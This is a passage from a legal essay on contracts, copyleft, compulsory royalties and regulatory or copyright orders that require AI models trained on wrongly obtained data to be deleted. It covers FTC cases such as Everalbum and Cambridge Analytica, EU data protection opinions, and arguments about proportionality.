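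McCabe would have courts look more closely at such terms when they give one side exclusive control over learning that copyright law deliberately leaves free, but he would not strike them all down. Courts would then ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcing the term would defeat the rule that copyright does not cover systems and methods.

The second concern is persuasive for a small business that clicks through standard terms, but weaker for a bank, which can hire lawyers and ask for its own adapter. McCabe replies that even large customers negotiate price and level of service but rarely control over what the model learns. His evidence is mainly the providers' published terms and his own experience, so it does not establish how often a determined customer could get better terms.

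American courts disagree about how far a contract can control information that copyright leaves free. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced limits on the use of an uncopyrightable database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. The Fifth Circuit had been less willing to enforce such contracts in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988). In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a ban on reverse engineering, although a dissenting judge thought this defeated the fair use defence.

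McCabe's argument could also be used against publishers, because a promise to retire a model restricts the use of grammar, facts and patterns that copyright does not protect, as well as any memorised text. But a publisher and a developer who have negotiated that promise openly both know what they are giving up, which is a good reason to enforce it.

### Training a rival on a model's answers

Developers who forbid customers to train competing models are themselves trying to control what others make from their material. Researchers call training a new model on a stronger model's answers distillation. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley point out that companies which trained on text from other people's websites now want to stop others doing the same to them.

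They doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. The developer probably has no copyright in its model's answers, and some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright does not protect. A ban on competition may also conflict with antitrust law. When they wrote in December 2024, no developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. For example, makers of open image generators had not sued the many users who broke their terms by creating sexual images of people without consent. They think cost alone cannot explain this, because some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

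The lack of lawsuits is only indirect evidence that the terms are unenforceable, since a company may have commercial reasons not to sue its customers. Suspending an account also has some effect without a court's help, but it does not reach outsiders. If a user posts a chatbot's answers on a website and a competitor collects them, the competitor has never agreed to the chatbot's terms. Henderson and Lemley note that the restrictions do not "run with" the output, unlike some restrictions on land, which bind each new owner.

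Distillation can also weaken a publisher's licence. Suppose one developer licenses books from a publisher and promises to retire its model after three years. A second developer trains a rival model on the first model's answers. When the first developer withdraws its model, the second model remains in use, and its developer owes the publisher nothing under the contract. The publisher could require the first developer to forbid distillation by its customers, but this protection would depend on the kind of term that Henderson and Lemley consider doubtful.

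Even a direct user is bound by the terms only if it had notice of them. Courts applied this requirement fairly loosely in the retention-of-title cases. An Irish court held a buyer to conditions printed in German on the back of order confirmations, because red print drew attention to them and the buyer had accepted them without objection. A company that opens an account and clicks "agree" is in a similar position.

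### Licences that pass to the next user

Copyleft licences, which Creative Commons calls share-alike, try to avoid the problem of outsiders. They let anyone use a program or text free of charge, but anyone who passes on an adaptation must license it under the same terms. Like the last sentence of the spinner's clause in *Clough Mill*, copyleft covers what others make from the material. But the spinner wanted to own the product, whereas a copyleft author wants it to be free for everyone.

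A developer that trains on copyleft code does not automatically have to publish its weights. The licence's conditions bind the developer only if it needs permission to train, and it needs none if training is fair use. If it does need permission, the code's author must still show that the weights count as an adaptation under the licence, and American courts have mostly rejected the idea that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. The author has a better case if the model has memorised the program. Even then, breaking a copyright licence usually leads to an infringement claim rather than an order to give the whole model away. Programmers have sued GitHub over Copilot, its coding assistant, and according to McCabe the Ninth Circuit heard an appeal in February 2026.

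Some developers attach copyleft terms to model weights. Henderson and Lemley think these terms are largely meaningless if nobody holds copyright in the weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model on condition that anyone who improves it also publishes the improvements. One company accepts the condition, downloads the weights and passes them to a second company, which improves them in secret. If copyright protected the weights, the second company would need a licence to copy them and would have to accept its terms. Without copyright, the developer can at most sue the first company for breach of contract.

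Legislation can strengthen terms like these. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain AI systems to put hidden markers in what the systems generate. A developer that licenses such a system must require the licensee to keep the markers, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled them. The statute then requires the licensee to stop using the system, whether or not anyone holds copyright in the weights.

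### Royalties without permission

A legislature can also replace negotiated licences with a compulsory one, as India has proposed. Developers may then train on protected works without permission but must pay the owners royalties. This is close to the German rule on processed goods, under which the maker keeps the product and pays for the material.

Such a scheme has advantages for authors who could never negotiate with a large developer. It covers companies that have signed nothing, and an author does not have to prove that a model memorised her book. How much she receives depends heavily on how the money is divided. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year and pays a 2 per cent royalty, or $20 million. If the scheme divides this by volume of text, the 120,000-token book in a training set of 15 trillion tokens earns 16 cents a year. If it divides the money equally among only the 482,460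 works in the *Bartz* settlement, each work earns about $41 a year.

The author gives up control in return. She cannot have the model retired, stop the developer from selling the weights or hold out for a higher fee. Publishers with valuable archives therefore have more to lose from a compulsory licence than novelists no developer would have approached. Unless the statute gives royalties priority in bankruptcy, an author will be an unsecured creditor if the developer fails, as Borden was for the price of its resin.

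## Orders to delete models trained on wrongly obtained data

A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model because of how the company obtained the training data. It usually gives nothing to the people the data came from, whereas a compulsory royalty pays authors and leaves the model in use. The best-known examples come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices.

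### Faces from a photo app

The Californian company Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in February 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. The feature was on by default, and most users could not turn it off until April 2019, although a help page suggested that it worked only for those who had enabled it. Everalbum also told users that deactivating an account would delete their photos, but it kept all of them until at least October 2019.

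Meanwhile, the company was combining millions of faces taken from users' photos with public datasets to train its own face recognition models. It did this four times between 2017 and 2019. It discarded the first two models and sent the third to a government laboratory for testing. It used the fourth in the app and in products that its business arm, Paravision, sold for security, access control and payments.

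The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, proposed in January 2021, required Everalbum to make three deletions. The company had 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to destroy face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) unless the user had expressly consented to them. It also had 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of its Ever app.

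The words "in part" set no minimum, so the company would have had to delete a model even if users' faces had made up only 1 per cent of its training data. The clause on models also lacks the consent exception in the clause on embeddings. It therefore covered the model trained on the fourth dataset, which contained only faces from the photos of users who had switched face recognition on. The FTC had a plausible reason to include that model, because the pop-up had asked users whether they wanted albums of themselves and their friends and did not mention training a product for security firms.

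Evidence that the faces had been used in training was enough to order the model's deletion, and nobody had to show that any face survived in the weights. Similarly, in *Silsbury*, evidence of what had gone into the whisky was enough.

The company, which renamed itself Paravision, had already closed the app in September 2020. In 2022 it reported that it had made all the required deletions. It said it now sold technology trained on public datasets, data from consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent, and that this technology ranked among the best in the world. The company had to delete its models under the order, but it kept its business and what its engineers had learned from building them.

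### A broken promise

In both counts of its complaint, the FTC accused Everalbum of misleading its users. It did not allege that training on their photos was unlawful in itself, and its order lets the company train on users' faces in future if it explains its purposes clearly and obtains express consent. The case was about consent, like John Moore's surviving claim against his doctor. The users did not become owners of the models and received no money.

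Everalbum accepted the order without admitting the allegations and gave up its right to challenge it, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed the same duty on a company that refused. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, welcomed the requirement that the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He noted that earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with wrongly obtained data. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty, but the FTC could not seek one for a first deception of this kind.

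The FTC issued its 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica without a settlement and with little opposition from the company. Facebook users were told that an app connected with the company would not download their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook IDs. A researcher used survey answers and "likes" from about 250,000 people to train an algorithm that predicted personality, and the app also gathered data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. The *Final Order* required the company to destroy any "work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from these data, and barred it from benefiting from them.

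By then Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and had not answered the complaint. Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, relied on the FTC's power to order companies to stop deceptive practices and to prevent similar ones. He described the duty to destroy algorithms but did not argue for it, since nobody had objected. A developer with a valuable model and good lawyers would object, and could argue that destroying the model punishes an old deception without preventing a new one. The FTC could answer that a company that keeps selling the model is still profiting from the deception. *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) gives the developer's argument some support, because the Supreme Court held there that the agency's power to seek injunctions did not let it recover money for past wrongs.

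The legal basis for deletion was firmer in the case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, because a federal statute restricts the collection of children's data without parental consent. The company ran a weight-loss programme for children called Kurbo. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the settlement required the deletion of models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's information. The FTC reported that a federal court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022.

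According to the FTC, its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The settlement went further than other orders by also requiring Rite Aid to direct third parties to do the same. Baker Botts' *FTC settles with Rite Aid over facial recognition* adds that the company could not use such systems for five years.

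### Alipay and OkCupid

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to lack the money for a purchase. It announced sanctions on Kakao Pay and Apple at the same time (PIPC, 2025). Kakao Pay had given Alipay the details of some 40 million users without their consent, to help build a scoring model that Apple had commissioned. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes the order as a sign that the country is at the leading edge of privacy enforcement. Kakao Pay sued over its sanctions, which included a fine of 5.96 billion won, but a Seoul court ruled against it in June 2026, according to Edaily. That judgment did not concern Alipay's model.

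The FTC has become more reluctant to order deletion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, contrary to its privacy policy. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, but does not require anyone to delete data or models. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador said on the day of the settlement that people viewed deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available.

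Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with any models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Everalbum had both broken its promise and trained the models, whereas here OkCupid broke the promise and Clarifai trained the models. The photos were twelve years old by then, so Clarifai may have lost little by deleting the models.

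### Destroying infringing copies

A copyright owner can ask a court for a remedy similar to an FTC deletion order. Section 503 of the US Copyright Act lets a court, in its final judgment, order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of copyright. The court can order the same for plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies.

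Weights could come under either part of the section. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, as Lemley and Cooper's test implies, the file holding its weights may be an infringing copy. Alternatively, a model that produces the whole novel from a few opening words works much like a printing plate. Richard Kadrey could not use either argument. If Meta's use of his *Sandman Slim* had been unlawful, he could ask for the destruction of the pirated file used in training, but not of the model. The FTC's wording would have covered the model because it was trained on the book.

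Under the section, a court "may" order destruction, so the judge has a choice. For ordinary injunctions, the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) requires judges to consider whether money would be enough, which side would suffer more and how the order would affect the public. A judge asked to order the destruction of a model with millions of users would probably weigh the same things. If training and any copy left in the weights are fair use, the court has no grounds to order destruction under the section.

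Section 503 also comes closer than the FTC's orders to giving rightsholders the weights. The House committee's report on the 1976 Act says that a judge could order infringing articles to be sold, or to be delivered to the plaintiff. Delivery might suit a publisher whose paperbacks had been pirated, but it would be a poor fit for a model trained on half a million people's books.

No American court is known to have used section 503 against a generative model, although the *New York Times* has asked for OpenAI's models to be destroyed.

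### The retired keeper's care notes

European data protection law can also apply to a model. Suppose a care home's notes about a resident end up in a training set. If the trained weights contain the resident's personal data, storing and using those weights counts as processing that data. The developer needs a legal basis, and the resident may be able to demand erasure.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract those data from it or that a query would produce them, even by accident. A model does not meet this test just because it consists of numbers. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone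 else is reasonably likely to use, and can examine the developer's tests and records.

The test for personal data is broader than the one in copyright because it covers facts as well as wording. A model that revealed a real person's diagnosis in new words would disclose personal data, but extraction tests that look for 50 matching tokens would miss it.

Under the Opinion, unlawful training does not automatically make every later use of a model unlawful. If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, regulators must judge case by case how far the original breach affects that use. A company that obtains the model from someone else should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, data protection law no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make that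 operation unlawful. The developer can still face a penalty for the training, and regulators can order it to delete the unlawfully used data or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper. It argued that large language models store no personal data, because tokens such as "light" and "house" are fragments that refer to nobody, and the model holds only the relationships between them. It considered attacks that extract training data generally too laborious to count against this view. On this view, the keeper could object to what a chatbot wrote about him, but he would have no rights over the weights, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

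The argument about fragments is too broad, because it would also apply to a text file, whose characters refer to nobody on their own. What matters is whether someone can put the keeper's notes back together. Later experiments, such as the recovery of *Harry Potter* from Llama, have weakened the argument about effort too. Even so, Hamburg may be right about most people. Morris and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to tell from a modern model whether it trained on an average item. The Board's test could lead to the same result for most people, but the developer would need evidence about its particular model.

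Courts have not settled the disagreement. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, but the case concerned planned training, not the deletion of a finished model. That September the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names may be personal for someone who can identify the people but not for a recipient who cannot. A company that downloads weights could use that reasoning if it cannot realistically extract the keeper's notes. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a model that outputs his diagnosis to anyone who asks. The Munich judges who found song lyrics in OpenAI's weights rejected an argument much like Hamburg's, though under copyright law.

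In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that may change the law. Under the proposal, a developer that found sensitive data, such as health records, in a model would have to remove them. If that took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the model from revealing them. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), which introduces a law professor's essay on training with personal data, still described the package in November 2026 as a future change to the law.

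### When destruction is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deletion orders are seriously flawed because they can require a company to destroy a model however little the disputed data contributed to it. In two hypothetical cases, a company could be ordered to destroy a face-recognition model because 40 per cent of its training images came from people who had not agreed, or a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens because 150 million of them (0.001 per cent) came from care-home notes that the developer had no right to use.

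| | Face-recognition model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Disputed share of the data | 40% | 0.001% |
| Training cost in proportion to that share | $80,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of training a replacement | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Replacement cost divided by proportional cost | 2.5 | 100,000 |

Destroying the face-recognition model is severe but understandable, since the model probably would not have worked nearly as well without the disputed faces. The language model would probably be much the same without the notes, and destroying it would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. A private claimant who could obtain such an order could also demand millions of dollars not to enforce it.

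A deletion order that applies to any model made even "in part" from the data resembles the old English rule on wrongful mixing, which the court abandoned in *The Ypatianna*. Deletion is even more wasteful because it destroys the model, whereas the old rule gave the mixture to the innocent owner.

Volume is a poor measure of harm, however. If the language model reveals the keeper's dementia to strangers, the fact that his notes were a billionth of the training set does not reduce the harm to him. A developer that expected to lose only $2,000 worth of notes would also have little reason to ask permission. *Position* (2026) argues that a law requiring companies to delete only the source files "effectively subsidizes the shortcut", because they keep what the model learned.

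That is a good argument for a substantial sanction, but not necessarily for deleting the model. EU regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches, which would deter most developers and leave the model available. The FTC had no such option against Everalbum or OkCupid, so its case for deletion was stronger than a European regulator's would usually be. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges should consider what the developer knew, how much hardship each side would face and whether a narrower order would be enough. Justice Cooley weighed similar factors when he let a man who had acted in good faith keep his barrel hoops.

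The narrower orders work best when the developer has planned for them. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes systems that average the answers of several sub-models, each trained on a different part of the data. If the care notes went into only one of a hundred equal parts, the developer could delete that sub-model and train a replacement without the notes for about $2 million, instead of retraining the whole system for $200 million. A court cannot impose this design on a model that already exists, but a regulator could require it for the next one. An adapter trained on the notes alone would be even easier to delete.

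For an ordinary language model, a court could order the developer to filter the keeper's details out of the answers. A filter can help quickly if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but it offers little protection once people can download the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that unlearning could in principle be a more targeted alternative to destruction, but the court would need a reliable way to check the result. The court could also let the developer keep the model for a fixed period if it pays for using the data and leaves the notes out of the next training run. Developers replace their models often, so this would cost far less than immediate destruction. It would suit a dispute over data the model has not memorised much better than one over a diagnosis that the model already reveals.

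An order can also make an exception for practical difficulty. The home-camera company Ring had to delete models and other products derived from certain face recordings unless this was technically infeasible, according to IAPP's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*. Such an exception needs careful wording, because a developer can truthfully say that it cannot remove one person's notes from a set of weights even though it can always delete the whole file.

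Regulators can also negotiate changes before ordering deletion. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the British regulator obtained data protection improvements from ten of the world's largest developers of foundation models. Early intervention has an advantage over deletion when a company plans to publish its weights. Everalbum could destroy models it controlled, and Rite Aid could instruct its suppliers to do the same, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.
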